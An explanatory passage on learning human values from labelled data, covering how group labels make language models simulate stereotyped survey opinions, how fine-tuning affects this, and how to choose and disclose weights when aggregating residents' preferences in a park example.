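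For value learning, a person's public statements can be better evidence than her private opinions. She may hold a prejudice that she would be ashamed to defend in public, and what she is willing to defend may be closer to what she thinks is right. Labels can record whether a view was expressed in private or in public, but the system's designers still have to decide which to learn from.

### When a group label becomes a stereotype

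A model given a label such as "Republican" or "aged 65 and over" may give everyone in the group the group's most typical opinion. Wei and Zhu describe how models that predict survey answers make people within a group too similar and can exaggerate differences between groups. Both errors could make a labelled model seem better at selection, because a model scores higher on a simple selection test when its answers differ clearly between labels.

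In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) used three large opinion surveys to measure the first error in four small models. They gave each model a description of a demographic group and a question, and calculated the probability that two independent answers would match. If 60% of a group favours leads and 40% doesn't, the answers of two members match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model answers "leads" 95% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.905, a ratio of 1.74 to the group's probability. Before any training on the surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92.

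The problem shrank with training. After about 3,000 examples of real answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. But a small amount of training could make the problem worse. The ratio for the model that started closest to the human level rose to 2.22 on one survey before coming back down. A developer with a few dozen documents from a small community might therefore produce a cruder caricature than one with none.

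This measure reflects only how varied the answers are. A model that reversed the proportions, with 40% for leads and 60% against, would have a perfect ratio of 1. A test for stereotypes has to compare the full distribution of answers with the group's real one, as Suh and colleagues did. It should also include people who belong to several groups at once, which that study leaves to future work.

The quality of the label also matters. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had models answer as personas built from anonymous public records of people's behaviour. The simulated answers matched a group's real answers much better when the personas were accurately assigned to that group. A source label such as "posts from this forum" avoids some of this risk because it describes only who wrote the text, without extending it to millions of people who didn't, as "Republicans"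 does. The weak results for common combinations of traits in Orlikowski's experiment are another reason for caution.

### Who chooses the weights

Even with perfect estimates of every resident's opinion, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Giving each resident one vote, which seems natural for a city park, leaves out visitors who use the park and counts residents who never go there. Weighting by use favours dog owners, who may go twice a day. Weighting by how much people stand to lose might favour the parents of small children. There is a moral argument for each of these options, and the choice between them changes who gets their way.

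Theory doesn't remove the need to choose. *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online textbook from Stanford, reviews results from social choice theory showing that no method of combining preferences is perfect. But theory can still rule out some options. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the park example, this rules out letting dogs into the playground, since everyone would rather let them run free only in the rest of the park. It doesn't settle whether dogs in the rest of the park should be on leads or run free, which is what people disagree about.

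When a model answers questions, it often doesn't need to choose one view. If asked what residents think about leads, it can report that 60% support them and 40% don't, and give each side's reasons. It can produce such an answer by simulating many individual respondents and counting their replies, or by estimating the shares directly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares the two approaches and warns that the order of the answer options can distort the simulated replies.

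Reward models can also produce a spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a range of scores, whereas ordinary preference learning gives it one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. The text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when the team mixed the two kinds of rating without labels. The method therefore detected that the ratings conflicted, but it couldn't identify which raters were on which side.

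Reporting a spread still involves choices, such as which groups to list and whether to mention the playground. Some decisions also require a single outcome, such as the park's rule about dogs. A reasonable approach then is to publish each group's estimate separately, state the weights and show how other weights would change the result. In the two-publisher example, the policy has majority support at both 0.76 and 0.55, but the hypothetical poll of readers gave 0.45. A council that saw all three figures would know that its conclusion depended on whose views it counted, and could debate this openly. Source labels help because they keep the estimates separate, so people who disagree with the weights can apply their own without retraining the model.
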